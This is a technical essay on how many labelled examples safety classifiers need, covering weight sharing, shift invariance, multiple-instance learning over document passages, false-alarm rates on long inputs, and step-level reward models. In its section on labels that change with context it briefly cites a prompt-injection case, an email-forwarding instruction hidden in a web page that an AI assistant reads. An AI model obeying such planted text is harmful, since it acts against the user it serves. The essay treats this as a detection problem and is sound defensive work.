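At constant noise, doubling the number of patches quadruples the FCN's lower bound and doubles the LCN's, while the CNN's upper bound rises by two thirds. These growth rates are the useful part of the result, and the counts should not be taken literally.

With 100 patches and σ = 1, even a classifier that knew w* exactly would be right only about 54% of the time, because the other 99 patches produce noise responses about as large as the signal. The formal theorems for the FCN and LCN assume that σ is at most about 1/√k, up to logarithmic factors, which is why the table includes σ² = 1/k. Under that assumption, doubling k only doubles the FCN's lower bound. Passages do not become less noisy as a document gets longer, so a sufficiently long document falls outside the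 theorems even when a good filter could still find the signal.

The constants are also far from tight. The FCN proof uses at least a million separate batches, which makes the constant in front of σ²k²d less than one millionth. The formal statements also include minimum numbers of examples, 40k for the FCN's lower bound and 80k·ln(kd) for the LCN's upper bound. The LCN's minimum makes sense, since 50 examples cannot include the signal in each of 100 patches. But for k = 100 and d = 50, the two minimums are 4,000 and about 68,000, so the theorems do not prove that an LCN needs fewer examples than an FCN at this size.

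### The same savings in other tasks

The k-fold saving from weight sharing also occurs when every patch affects the label. In *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks*, Mori and Weber (2026) studied labels generated by a CNN that applies one filter at all k positions and adds up the responses. They trained a CNN and an LCN on a stream of new examples and derived equations for the error that become exact as d grows. If the contents of different positions are uncorrelated, the LCN's error follows the same curve as the CNN's but takes exactly k times as many examples to reach each point. Each example corrects the CNN's shared filter k times, once for every position, but corrects each of the LCN's separate filters only once.

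Weight sharing also helps without locality. *Symmetry-Aware Feature Learning* (2026) studies labels that depend on r shifted copies of a filter that spans the whole input. A network that shares its weights across those shifts needs r times fewer examples than one that learns each copy separately, up to logarithmic factors. The paper proves both upper and lower bounds, so the factor of r does not come from a loose analysis.

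The evidence on locality alone is more mixed. Mori and Weber gave the CNN a filter wider than the true one. The number of examples it needed then grew in proportion to d·log d, compared with d for a filter of the correct width. A wide filter can hold the pattern at several offsets, and early in training it holds a blend of them. Training then stalls until one offset dominates. Random differences in the starting weights determine which offset that is. These differences are of order 1/√d and grow exponentially, so the delay is proportional to log d. This result comes from solving the equations numerically.

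A logarithm is small compared with the factor of k in extra samples that the FCN needs to locate the patches. However, Mori and Weber hold the number of positions constant while d grows, so an increase in samples that depends only on that number would not appear in their growth rates. Their wide filter also still shares weights, unlike an FCN.

*Does Sparse Connectivity Improve Generalization?* (2026) studies locality through the stability of gradient descent. With a given step size, training can settle only where the loss does not curve too sharply, and this can favour solutions that work well on new data. The main analysis covers a network with small receptive fields, shared weights and an average over all positions. In an appendix, the paper considers a network without the weight sharing and averaging, and argues that only the small receptive fields are essential for the effect.

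### How well the task matches a safety filter

The largest mismatch with a filter's training data is that every input in the Dynamic Signal Distribution contains a noisy copy of w*, whatever its label. Harmless documents in a filter's training data lack a request for attack code; they do not contain its opposite. The model by Barnfield and colleagues, in which negative inputs are pure noise, is closer in this respect. If harmless inputs were pure noise, they would provide no information about w*, and the lower bound of order σ²kd for the LCN would apply to the harmful examples alone. If 1% of the labelled documents were harmful, the total number of documents needed would be 100 times larger. With only ten harmful documents, the pattern would have appeared in at most ten of an LCN's 800 patches.

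A network can solve this task by finding the strongest response and outputting its sign, without deciding whether a signal is present. A safety filter has to make that decision, and it may need a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 or lower. The theorems bound an average error over equally common classes, so they do not show how many examples a filter needs to reach that rate.

Patch boundaries are another simplification. A forty-word request that starts in the middle of a forty-word patch has half its words in that patch and half in the next. The words don't line up with the filter's weights in either patch, so both responses could fall below the threshold. A filter that moves along the text one word at a time would avoid this, but it would produce forty times as many scores and give noise more chances to exceed the threshold. Karp and colleagues name the misaligned case as an open problem.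 Mori and Weber's filters overlap, but they move one position at a time, so a pattern still cannot begin partway through a position.

Real filters also have to detect many kinds of harm, phrased in many ways. Karp and colleagues note that their result extends to up to d orthogonal signals, if they are all in the same patch and the sum of their strengths determines the label. Lahoti and colleagues leave signals in several patches at once to future work. A filter that has to learn several unrelated patterns presumably has to divide its harmful examples among them, and weight sharing would not help with that, because it only lets the filter recognize a pattern learned in one place when it appears in another.

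The assumption of independent noise could matter more for the choice of architecture. Passages from one document usually share a subject and style, so their contents are correlated. Mori and Weber show that correlation can reduce or even reverse the advantage of weight sharing when labels are noisy. They compare the error remaining after long training at the same small learning rate. For six positions with a correlation of 0.5 and true weights of unit size, their formulas give an error 3.2 times as high for the CNN as for the LCN. An error in the CNN's shared filter has similar effects at all positions, and these add up, while the errors in the LCN's separate filters are unrelated, so their effects partly cancel.

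The ranking changes again when each network uses its best learning rate for the amount of data available. The LCN then has lower error when examples are few and the correlation is strong, but the CNN has lower error once there are enough examples. Developers of safety filters often have few harmful examples and correlated passages, the conditions that favour the LCN here. But in Mori and Weber's task every position contributes to the label, so mistakes from all positions add to the total error. A threshold that sets most harmless responses to zero would remove many of these mistakes, so the effect may be weaker when only one passage matters. Mori and Weber suggest studying a signal in a single patch as an extension. Until someone analyses that case with correlated noise, it is unclear how much of the k-fold saving would remain in real documents.

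The single-layer LCN and CNN score each patch separately, so they cannot represent a harm that arises only from a combination of passages. For example, page 3 of a document might name a hospital's network as the target, and page 50 might request a login script. Lahoti and colleagues propose studying how additional layers capture dependencies between patches, and Karp and colleagues also leave deeper networks to future work.

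## Building in the symmetry or teaching it with moved examples

A developer can make a classifier detect a harmful passage regardless of its position by designing the network to do so, as in a CNN, or by pasting the same passage at many positions in the training documents. The second method is a form of data augmentation, which adds altered copies of labelled examples to the training set. On the moving-signal task, weight sharing reduces the number of training examples needed by up to a factor of k, the number of patches. Other theorems show how much a symmetry helps for whole classes of tasks.

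### What averaging over positions removes

Elesedy and Zaidi (2021), in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*, start from an arbitrary predictor f. They average its outputs over all moved copies of an input, which gives an invariant predictor f̄. The remainder, f⊥ = f − f̄, is the part that depends on position. If the true labels do not depend on position and every position is equally likely, then

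squared test error of f − squared test error of f̄ = average of (f⊥)²

Suppose a detector should output 1 for a request, but outputs 0.9 when the request is on page 3 and 0.5 when it is on page 50. Its mean squared error is 0.13. The averaged detector outputs 0.7 in both places and has an error of 0.09. The difference of 0.04 is the square of 0.2, the distance of each score from the average. The equation holds because f⊥ averages to zero over positions, so it is uncorrelated with anything that ignores position, including the true label. Averaging therefore always lowers the error unless f is already invariant.

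Elesedy and Zaidi calculate the exact gain from averaging over a symmetry for linear predictors fitted by least squares. If the inputs are 1,000 independent Gaussian numbers and the symmetry consists of the 1,000 shifts that wrap around from the end of the input to the start, a linear predictor is invariant only if all its weights are equal. So 999 of its 1,000 dimensions depend on position. With label noise of variance σ² and n > 1,001 examples, the expected gain is σ²·999/(n − 1,001).

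In the table, the noise and the true signal both have variance 1, and the errors exclude the unavoidable error from noisy test labels. A predictor that always outputs 0 therefore has an error of 1. Elesedy and Zaidi's formulas give the difference between the two middle columns, and standard least-squares formulas give the rest.

| Labelled examples | 1,000 free weights | The same predictor, averaged after training | One shared weight from the start |
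|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.01 | 0.81 | 0.010 |
| 2,000 | 1.00 | 0.001 | 0.0005 |
| 11,000 | 0.10 | 0.0001 | 0.00009 |

With 100 examples, averaging after training achieves little, because the fitted weights capture only about a tenth of the true signal and averaging cannot restore the rest. The predictor with a shared weight has only one number to learn. So when labels are scarce, it matters a great deal whether the symmetry is present during training.

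### The value of a thousand shifts

The linear example exaggerates the gain, because a shift-invariant linear predictor can only add up its inputs and so cannot recognize a pattern. Kernel methods can learn more complicated functions. They predict a label from a new input's similarities to the training examples, and an invariant kernel treats all shifted copies of an input as the same input.

Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, prove that for a finite group G of transformations the error is at most proportional to

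[σ² / (n·|G|)]^(s/(s + d/2))

Here |G| is the number of transformations, d is the dimension of the input space and s measures the smoothness of the true function, roughly the number of derivatives it has. The number of examples n appears only in the product n·|G|, so with 1,000 shifts, ten labelled documents count as 10,000. They also prove that no other method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor.

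How much the error bound falls depends on s relative to d. If s = d, the exponent is 2/3, and 1,000 shifts reduce the bound 100-fold at the same number of labels. If d = 1,000 and s = 10, the exponent is about 0.02 and the bound falls by only 13%, because extra labels help very little with such a rough function. A harmful request can become harmless when one word changes, so a safety classifier may have to learn a fairly rough function.

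The thousandfold figure assumes that the labels are exactly invariant. It also assumes that text shifted off the end of the document reappears at the start, because otherwise the shifts do not form a group. The theorem covers kernel regression, not networks that learn their own features. The shifts also move the whole document. Moving a passage against a fixed background requires a different group, such as all reorderings of the patches, of which there are 800! for 800 patches.

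An 800!-fold saving is unrealistic. *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability* (2021) shows that the gain approaches the group's size only as the number of examples grows. *Learning with invariances in random features and kernel models* (Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari, 2021) finds that for the d wrap-around shifts of an input of length d, learning a polynomial of degree ℓ takes on the order of d^(ℓ−1) examples with an invariant kernel and d^ℓ with an ordinary one. With d = 1,000 and degree 2, that is thousands of examples instead of millions. The paper also gives an example with infinitely many shifts in which the gain is still only a factor of d.

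Direct measurements of how much data built-in symmetry saves are rare and so far imprecise. In *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate*, Adly (2026) trained small networks to classify points on a ring whose labels repeat every twelfth of a turn. A network that averaged its output over the 12 matching rotations reached 80% accuracy with 400 examples, while an unrestricted network of the same size needed 6,400. The ratio of 16 is near the theoretical 12, but it is a rough estimate because the experiment doubled the sample size at each step. A rerun with finer steps was inconclusive, and its best estimate of how the advantage grows with the number of rotations had the opposite sign.

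### Bounds that depend on the size of the weights

Behboodi and Cesa (2024), in *On the Sample Complexity of One Hidden Layer Networks*, separate the effects of equivariance, weight sharing and locality. In their basic network, each filter acts at every position, or more generally after every transformation in a group. An activation function and a pooling rule follow, and a last layer takes a weighted sum. With probability at least 1 − δ,

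test error ≤ training error + 2·b·M₁·M₂/√m + 4·√(2·log(4/δ)/m)

where m is the number of training examples, b is the largest length of an input vector, and M₁ and M₂ are limits on the lengths of the output-weight vector and the filter-weight vector. If b·M₁·M₂ = 10 and δ = 0.01, the two added terms come to 0.34 for 10,000 examples and 0.17 for 40,000. The number of inputs, filters and positions does not appear in the formula. Behboodi and Cesa also construct data on which the complexity measure behind the proof matches the main term up to a constant, so the same method cannot give a much better general bound.

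This does not prove that a CNN needs fewer examples than an FCN. If the pooling rule is the mean, an FCN that reproduces the CNN at all 1,000 positions has a first-layer weight vector about 32 (√1,000) times as long as the CNN's. But its output weight vector, which includes the division by 1,000, is about 1/32 as long, so the bound is the same.

More surprisingly, weight sharing can have the same bound without equivariance. Take three inputs and a filter with weights a, b and c. The three units of a CNN with wrap-around shifts have the weights (a, b, c), (c, a, b) and (b, c, a). Another network could arrange the same weights arbitrarily, such as (a, b, c), (b, a, c) and (c, b, a). This second network has the same bound, even though moving a pattern along its input does not simply move the response to another unit. In general, the bound requires the fixed vectors that the shared weights multiply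 to have length 1 and be at right angles to one another within each unit.

The two networks can still perform very differently on a phrase that can appear anywhere in the input. The bound limits only the difference between training and test error, and it holds whether or not the data are symmetric. The scrambled network would presumably fit the training set worse, or need larger weights to fit it equally well.

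Locality multiplies the main term by √(O/|G|), where O is the largest number of patches that contain any one input. For a filter of width 40 that moves in single steps over 1,000 positions, O is 40 and the factor is 0.2, so the main term reaches a given value with 25 times fewer examples. Locality also makes the filter less expressive. Developers cannot severely restrict both the number of non-zero weights and the number of frequencies, because by the uncertainty principle of Fourier analysis, a filter made up of B frequencies has at least |G|/B non-zero weights. With 1,000 positions, a filter of ten frequencies spans at least 100 of them, and one with 40 non-zero weights must use at least 25 frequencies.

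Behboodi and Cesa tested these bounds on rotated images, using rotations and reflections instead of shifts. The networks were trained to separate digits up to 4 from larger ones, or the first five classes of a photograph collection from the other five. The quantity M₁M₂/√m rose and fell with the measured gap between training and test error, across symmetry groups and sample sizes. Larger groups generally had smaller gaps, although some medium-sized groups had the smallest.

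A small gap between training and test error did not always mean a good classifier. On 3,200 photographs, filters limited to low frequencies had the smallest gaps but fitted the data worse and had lower test accuracy. Allowing higher frequencies improved accuracy up to a point, and improved it further with more training data. A safety filter that reads only very short regions could fail similarly, with training and test errors that are close together but both high.

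The guarantees weaken for deeper networks. With three hidden layers and 1,000 positions, the bound has an extra factor of 1,000, and Behboodi and Cesa doubt that such bounds explain the behaviour of deep networks. Their bounds for max pooling also depend on the number of filters and the logarithm of the group's size. They suspect this dependence is an artefact of the proof.

### Moving the passage in the training data

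Augmentation can turn ten labeled harmful passages into 10,000 training examples by pasting each one at 1,000 positions. Mei and colleagues note that, for kernel regression, training on all the moved copies is mathematically equivalent to using an invariant kernel, so it saves exactly as many labels, but it takes more computation. Augmentation requires the similarities between all pairs of the 10,000 examples, which is 100 million numbers. An invariant kernel requires 100 similarities, each averaged over 1,000 shifts, or 100,000 numbers. In a neural network, every copy requires another pass through a document, which takes a lot of computation when documents are long.

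Networks match the kernel result only under idealized conditions. *Equivariant Neural Tangent Kernels* (2024) shows that if infinitely wide networks start from different random weights and all train on every moved copy, their average prediction is exactly equivariant. *Boosting Data Augmentation with Stochastic Weight Averaging* (2026) points out that a single network of finite width is only approximately equivariant. Developers could average several networks, but they would then have to train and run all of them.

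Experiments disagree on the size of the remaining gap. *Do we need equivariant models for molecule generation?* (2025) cites one study in which equivariant CNNs had no advantage in image classification and another in which they clearly beat augmented CNNs at labelling regions of spherical images. In the second study, larger models and more data narrowed the gap without closing it.

In Adly's comparison, the augmented network never reached 80% accuracy with four or more rotations, even with 6,400 examples. This failure is weak evidence about pasting a passage at many positions, because Adly did not use ordinary augmentation. Ordinary augmentation computes a loss for each copy, whereas Adly's network computed its training loss on the average score of the rotated copies, so training never required the score of any single copy to be right. When the network also averaged its scores over all rotations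 at test time, it matched the equivariant network exactly, which is unsurprising because the two networks performed the same computation.

The positions of the copies also matter. *The geometry of invariant learning* (2026) derives a bound on the gap between training and test error, and one term of the bound measures how far the augmented data differ from the original data. If real requests mostly come at the beginning or end of a document, copies spread evenly over all positions increase this term. Such copies may still be worthwhile if attackers choose unusual positions. However, neither augmentation nor built-in symmetry adds new phrasings.

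### Keeping or learning locality

Networks can also acquire locality from a temporary constraint. In *Finding the Needle in the Haystack with Convolutions*, D'Ascoli, Sagun and colleagues (2019) trained a CNN for a while, rewrote it as an equivalent fully connected network (FCN), and continued training with all weights free. The weights stayed close to those of a CNN, and the network performed better than an FCN trained from scratch. When they switched at an intermediate stage of training, it also outperformed the original CNN.

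*Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch* (Neyshabur, 2020) trained a fully connected network (FCN) with a variant of the sparsity penalty that aggressively removes small weights. The surviving connections were mostly local, and accuracy on a standard set of small photographs reached 85%, a record for FCNs at the time. *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks* (Ingrosso and Goldt, 2022) showed that local filters can emerge in an FCN without such a penalty, provided the inputs have sharp local structure that Gaussian data lack. These networks have to learn locality from data, so they are of limited help to a developer with ten harmful examples. Starting from a network that already has locality, as d'Ascoli and colleagues did, is closer to fine-tuning a pretrained language model.

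### The symmetries of a transformer

Most language models are transformers, which combine information from different words through self-attention. For each word, a self-attention layer computes a weighted mean of vectors from all the words, with weights that depend on how well the words' vectors match. A sum does not depend on the order of its terms, so if these vectors contain no information about position, reordering the words only reorders the outputs. This property, called permutation equivariance, is too much symmetry for a classifier because "the nurse reported the hacker" and "the hacker reported the nurse" would produce the same set of outputs.

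Designers therefore add position codes. An absolute code assigns a separate vector to each position, so the same request has different representations at word 100 and word 20,000, and the model has to learn from data that they are equivalent. A relative code adjusts the match between two words according to the distance between them. When a whole passage moves, the distances between its words stay the same, so relative codes favour shift-equivariance.

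The equivariance is still not exact. The attention weights add up to one over all the words a layer can read, so the surrounding text affects them. Models that generate text also use a causal mask, which hides all later words. If all match scores are equal, the first word of a document gets a weight of 1/100 in the average computed at word 100, but only 1/20,000 at word 20,000. Later layers could use this difference to estimate position even without a position code. The edges of the input also break the symmetry, because a passage at the start has nothing before it. Behboodi and Cesa note that edges make ordinary CNNs only approximately equivariant as well. A guardrail model or a probe therefore inherits only a tendency to treat positions alike, and developers need to test moved copies of passages to measure its strength.

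### When moving the passage changes the label

The sentence "Write a program that locks every computer in the hospital" is harmful as a user's request but harmless when it quotes an extortionist in a news report the user wants summarized. A classifier that gives the sentence the same score in both contexts must get one of them wrong. If 70% of the inputs with this sentence are requests and 30% are quotations, it will misclassify at least 30% of them, however many labeled examples it is trained on. The reverse also happens. "Forward my emails to this address" is an ordinary instruction from the account's owner, but an attack if it is hidden in a web page that an AI assistant is reading.

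The label does stay the same when the whole news report moves, quotation included. To use this narrower symmetry, a classifier has to read the sentence together with whatever marks it as a quotation. The words "the message read" may come immediately before it, but the user's instruction to summarize the report could be 30,000 words away, too far for a filter that reads 40 words at a time. Developers can preserve the distinction in augmented data by pasting requests at many points in the user's own text with a harmful label, and into quoted reports with a harmless one. If they keep the harmful label when they paste requests into news reports, the classifier will learn to flag reports that only quote a request.

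Building in a symmetry that is only partly true can still help when labels are scarce. In the linear example with 1,000 inputs, suppose the true function has a position-dependent part of variance 0.2. Averaging over positions discards this part and adds 0.2 to the error. A model that keeps this part must estimate it from noisy labels, which adds 999/(n − 1,001) to the error when there are n examples. Averaging is therefore better between about 1,000 and 6,000 examples, and worse beyond that.

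*Certified World Models* (2026) reports a similar crossover in a simulated physical system with rotational symmetry. The networks were trained on a limited range of angles and tested on the full circle. When the symmetry was exact, the equivariant network's error on the new angles was 68 to 320 times lower than the unrestricted network's. As the experimenters distorted the system, the equivariant network's error rose smoothly. The unrestricted network became the better one once the measured violation of the symmetry passed a threshold between 0.01 and 0.06, depending on the random start. Averaging over the wrong rotations did clearly worse than averaging over the right ones, but the data did not settle whether it was worse than no averaging.

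Such results have led researchers to relax the constraint. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) lists several methods, including weight sharing that allows some variation between positions, and names data augmentation as the most common, including for language. But a small relaxation everywhere does not suit the quotation problem, where most moves do not change the label and a few reverse it. *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments* (2025) addresses a comparable problem for agents that learn by trial and error. Its method prevents errors that arise where the symmetry fails from spreading to the agent's estimates elsewhere. A safety classifier would similarly have to recognize from context when a sentence is a quotation, which requires labelled examples of the same sentences both quoted and unquoted.

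## One label for many positions: multiple-instance learning and reward models

A reviewer who marks a 32,000-word document as harmful often doesn't record which passage was the reason. If the document consists of 800 passages of 40 words, the classifier gets one label for all 800 and must learn from such labels what a harmful passage looks like. Multiple-instance learning addresses this problem by training on bags of instances, where each bag has a label but its instances don't. A bag is positive if at least one of its instances is positive. Here each document is a bag and its passages are the instances.

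Multiple-instance learning comes from drug design. A molecule can take several shapes, and it binds to a site on a protein if at least one of them fits. An experiment shows whether the molecule binds but not which shape was responsible.

### How many labelled documents it takes

Sabato and Tishby (2011), in *Multi-Instance Learning with Any Hypothesis Class*, work out how the number of labels needed for learning depends on the number of instances per bag (here, passages per document). They assume that the learner applies one rule to every passage and combines the results in a way fixed in advance, such as flagging the document if the rule flags any passage. This example amounts to sharing weights across passages and taking the maximum of the outputs.

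Their bounds depend on the VC dimension of the set of passage rules the learner can choose from. This is the largest number of passages that the rules can label in every possible way. Suppose each passage has a single score, and each rule flags all passages that score above some cut-off. By moving the cut-off, the learner can flag any one passage or leave it unflagged. But it cannot flag the lower-scoring of two passages without also flagging the other, so the VC dimension is 1. For rules that check whether a weighted sum of 40 numbers is positive, the VC dimension is 40. At a given accuracy, the number of examples a learner needs is roughly proportional to the VC dimension.

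Let the passage rules have VC dimension d and the training set have m documents of r passages each. The proof counts the different ways the learner could label the documents.

1. Two passage rules that agree on every passage also agree on every document. The learner therefore has at most as many ways to label the documents as to label the passages.
2. Rules with VC dimension d can label N points in at most (e·N/d)^d ways, where e is 2.718…. For large N this is far less than 2^N, the number of all conceivable labellings.
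3. The training set has N = m·r passages, so there are at most (e·m·r/d)^d ways to label the documents.
4. Labelling m documents in every possible way takes 2^m labellings. This is possible only if m is at most d·log₂(e·m·r/d), where r appears only inside the logarithm.

For 1,000 documents with one passage each and d = 40, step 3 allows at most about 2^244 labellings. With 800 passages each, it allows about 2^629, far fewer than the 2^1000 possible. Solving the inequality in step 4 shows that the VC dimension of document rules is at most 2d·log₂(2e·r), or 16 if that is larger, where r is the number of passages per document. For d = 40, this bound is 435 with 8 passages per document and 967 with 800. Doubling the length to 1,600 passages adds only 80.

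The logarithm is unavoidable in general. Sabato and Tishby construct passage rules with VC dimension 1 that can label three documents of eight passages in all eight possible ways. Each rule flags passages at only one of the eight positions, and that choice, written as three binary digits, determines which of the three documents it flags. A choice among r positions can encode log₂ r document labels in this way. For rules based on a weighted sum of 40 numbers, with 800 passages per document, they prove a document-level VC dimension of at least 130.

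They also prove a bound that depends on the average number of passages per document, so a few very long documents have little effect on it. The gap between training and test error is at most about 34·√(d·ln(4e·r)/m), where r is now the average. With d = 40, guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.1 would take about 21 million labelled documents of 8 passages each, or 42 million of 800 passages each. These counts are far too high to guide data collection, but the requirement only about doubles when documents become a hundred times longer.

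Lahoti and colleagues' upper bound for the CNN was proportional to k + d, so it grew linearly with the number of patches. This does not conflict with Sabato and Tishby's result, because Lahoti and colleagues' bound is for gradient descent on noisy patches, while Sabato and Tishby assume a learner that finds the best-fitting rule.

Such a learner may still pick the wrong kind of passage. If every training bag contains both a positive and a negative instance, all bags are positive and the labels do not help the learner tell the two kinds apart. Similarly, if every harmful document combined a request for attack code with the same role-play introduction, a rule that detected the introduction would fit the labels as well as one that detected the request. The bounds also concern the share of all documents that the learner misclassifies. If one document in 100,000 is harmful, a classifier that never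 flags anything misclassifies only 0.001% of them.

### Finding the rule

The best-fitting rule can be hard to find even with enough labels. If ten harmful documents have 800 passages each, there are about 10²⁹ ways to guess which passage made each one harmful.

The problem is easier if the passages in a document are statistically independent. Blum and Kalai (1998), in *A Note on Learning from Multiple-Instance Examples*, show that the learner can then treat it as ordinary learning with one-sided label noise. The learner takes one random passage from each document and gives it the document's label. The only mislabeled passages are harmless ones from harmful documents, and because passages are independent, every harmless passage is equally likely to be mislabeled. Many learning algorithms can cope with such noise.

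They may need many more labels to do so. If half the documents are harmful and each document has 800 independent passages, only about one in 580 of the passages labelled harmful is actually harmful. Blum and Kalai give an efficient algorithm for learning rules that flag a passage if each of its d numbers lies in a certain interval. To reach an error of ε, it needs on the order of d²·r/ε² documents, ignoring logarithms, where r is the number of passages per document. Earlier results required about r times as many documents, but the number still grows linearly with r.

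Passages from real documents are not independent. For arbitrary documents, Auer and colleagues had proved that no algorithm can learn these interval rules in time polynomial in both d and r unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. The proof covers only algorithms that must output an interval rule, so it does not rule out efficient learning of other kinds of rules.

Sabato and Tishby provide an algorithm that works for arbitrary documents if there is an efficient learner for single passages that can handle one-sided errors.

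1. Give every passage the label of its document. Passages from harmful documents get only 1/r of the weight of those from harmless ones, because most of their labels are wrong.
2. Run the single-passage learner on these labels and apply the resulting rule to whole documents. If flagging every document would do better, do that instead.
3. Increase the weight of the documents that the rule gets wrong, and repeat. The final classifier is a weighted vote of all the rules.

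The third step is boosting, a standard way to combine many rules that are each only slightly better than chance. The running time is polynomial in r, so the algorithm counts as efficient in theory, but for 10,000 documents of 800 passages the guarantee assumes about 750 million rounds of boosting. The error bound for the final classifier also requires a number of documents that grows as r², ignoring logarithmic factors, so documents 100 times longer need 10,000 times as many labels. This is only an upper bound for one algorithm, and another efficient method might need only the logarithmic number.

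Developers of neural classifiers usually train on document labels by gradient descent, which has no comparable guarantee. If the document's score is the maximum over passages, each update changes only the score of the current highest-scoring passage. At the start of training, that passage is more or less a random one of the 800.

### False alarms in long inputs

A rule that flags an input if any position looks harmful gives each position a chance to cause a false alarm. If the classifier errs independently at each harmless position with probability e (from here on an error rate, not 2.718…), an input of L positions escapes with probability (1 − e)^L. The share of harmless inputs that the filter flags is therefore

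1 − (1 − e)^L

With an error rate e of one in a million per position, the formula gives a false alarm on 9.5% of harmless inputs of 100,000 positions, or about 950,000 in every 10 million. To keep the share at 0.1%, e has to be about one in 100 million.

The developer can lower e by raising the cut-off, but the classifier will then miss more harmful passages. In the table's example, scores at harmless positions follow a normal distribution, and the target pattern produces one score with the same spread but a mean six standard deviations higher.

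| Positions | Harmless inputs flagged at e = 1 in a million | e needed for 0.1% | Cut-off, in standard deviations | Target patterns caught at that cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 in 1 million | 4.75 | 89% |
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 1 in 10 million | 5.20 | 79% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 1 in 100 million | 5.61 | 65% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 1 in 1 billion | 6.00 | 50% |

The cut-off rises slowly because extreme values are very rare in a normal distribution. Real scores may be extreme more often, for instance on harmless texts about computer security. The cut-off would then have to rise faster, and recall would fall faster.

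Errors at neighbouring positions are rarely independent, because a phrase that misleads the classifier at one word often misleads it at the next few. When e is one in a million, inputs of 100,000 positions average 0.1 false alarms each whether or not the errors are correlated, but correlation concentrates the alarms in fewer inputs. If errors always affect blocks of 100 positions together, an input has only 1,000 independent chances of a false alarm, and the share of inputs flagged falls from 9.5% to 0.1%.

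Correlation between errors helps less when it comes from the document's subject. Suppose all false alarms occur in security manuals, which make up 1% of harmless inputs and have an error rate of one in 10,000 per position. The average is still one in a million, but almost every manual triggers an alarm. The filter flags only 1% of harmless inputs, yet it is useless to anyone who works with these manuals. To reduce that share to 0.1%, it would have to flag only a tenth of the manuals. That takes an error rate of about one in a million on manuals and one in 100 million on average, the same average that independent errors would require.

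The filter could also require alarms at two or more positions. With independent errors and e at one in a million, this reduces the share of harmless 100,000-position inputs flagged from 9.5% to 0.5%. Sabato and Tishby's bound on the VC dimension covers any fixed way of combining passage labels, so it is no higher for this rule. But the filter would miss a harmful passage that triggers only one alarm, and the rule helps little when false alarms occur at consecutive positions. Averaging the scores avoids the growth in false alarms, but it dilutes the target pattern. Attention weights are a learned compromise between averaging and using only the highest score.

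Developers cannot infer the false positive rate on long inputs from tests on short ones unless they know how errors are correlated. They can measure it directly, but to be 95% confident that it is below 0.1%, they need about 3,000 long harmless documents with no false alarms.

### Learning step rewards from whole-trajectory labels

Reward models are also trained on labels that lack detail. They usually learn from one judgement per answer, although one flawed step may decide whether the answer is good. Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, applied multiple-instance learning to this problem in simulated environments. Their bags are trajectories, which are records of an agent's states and actions, and each trajectory is labelled with its total reward. The reward model must infer how much each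 step contributed to that total.

Here the label is a sum over steps, so one bad step does not by itself make a trajectory bad. The reward for a step can also depend on what happened earlier. In one task, the agent earns a reward for being in a treasure zone only if it has already picked up a key elsewhere. The state includes only the agent's position, so a model that processes each step separately cannot determine whether the agent has the key. Early and colleagues therefore used recurrent networks (LSTMs), which carry a memory from step to step. A safety classifier needs a similar memory if one passage is harmful only because of an earlier one.

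They compared four models on five tasks. The table gives the mean squared errors on the key task, averaged over ten runs.

| Model | Error on the trajectory's total | Error on single steps |
|---|---|---|
| Scores each step separately, without memory | 7.764 | 0.011 |
| LSTM that predicts the total directly | 0.360 | 0.010 |
| LSTM that predicts each step's reward and adds them up | 0.488 | 0.002 |
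| The same, with direct access to the current step as well as the memory | 0.391 | 0.001 |

The LSTM that predicts the total reward directly gives the most accurate totals. However, its step rewards are hardly more accurate than those of the model without memory, though they varied widely between runs. It calculates a step's reward by subtracting the total predicted before the step from the total predicted after it. Training never uses these differences, so it does not correct errors in them. An accurate prediction for the whole trajectory is therefore weak evidence that a model has located the steps responsible.

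This mattered when Early and colleagues trained agents on the learned rewards. In a version of a moon-landing game, the agent had to land, stay on the pad for 50 steps, take off again and hover. Only agents trained with the model in the last row reliably learned to hover. In two of the five tasks, that model's agents did better than agents trained on the true rewards, perhaps because its memory made the relevant history easier to use.

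All labels in these experiments came from a program that knew the true reward. To imitate human error, Early and colleagues swapped labels between trajectories. On nearly every measure, they had to swap at least 30% of the labels before the best model performed as badly as the model without memory did with correct labels. They left tests with human judges for future work.

### Labelling the steps

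*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) tested how much a reward model improves when people label each step of a solution. A version of GPT-4 wrote solutions to competition mathematics problems, one step per line. People marked each step as correct, incorrect or neutral, and stopped at the first incorrect one. The dataset has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions.

They trained one reward model on these step labels and another on outcome labels, which record only whether the final answer is correct. The second model was trained to predict the solution's outcome label at every token, and they used its prediction at the last token as the solution's score. Copying one label to every position resembles the first step of Sabato and Tishby's algorithm, but here each prediction is based on all the text up to that token. Lightman and colleagues tested each reward model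 by using it to pick the best of many solutions to each problem and checking that solution's final answer.

Choosing among 1,860 solutions per problem, the step-trained model picked a correct answer for 78.2% of 500 test problems, more than the outcome-trained model or a majority vote among the solutions' final answers. On 234 questions from exams that were recent at the time, with 100 solutions per question, it reached 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the outcome-trained model and 61.3% for the majority vote. Its lead over the outcome-trained model was largest in calculus (86.7% against 68.9%) and smallest in contest mathematics (53.2% against 49.1%).

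These figures do not isolate the effect of the labels. The outcome-trained model was trained on about ten times as many solutions, and the step-trained model's were mostly wrong solutions that people had labelled because they looked convincing. A correct final answer can also follow from faulty reasoning, which makes the outcome label misleading.

Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment that used their large step-trained model in place of human labellers. They trained small reward models on identical solutions, from 1 to 200 per problem, and varied only the labels. Step labels worked best at every size. Outcome labels based on whether the large model accepted every step came second, and outcome labels based on checking the final answer came last. So part of the disadvantage of outcome labels in the main experiment may come from solutions that reach the right answer by faulty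 reasoning. The rest of the disadvantage remains even when the outcome label correctly summarises the step labels.

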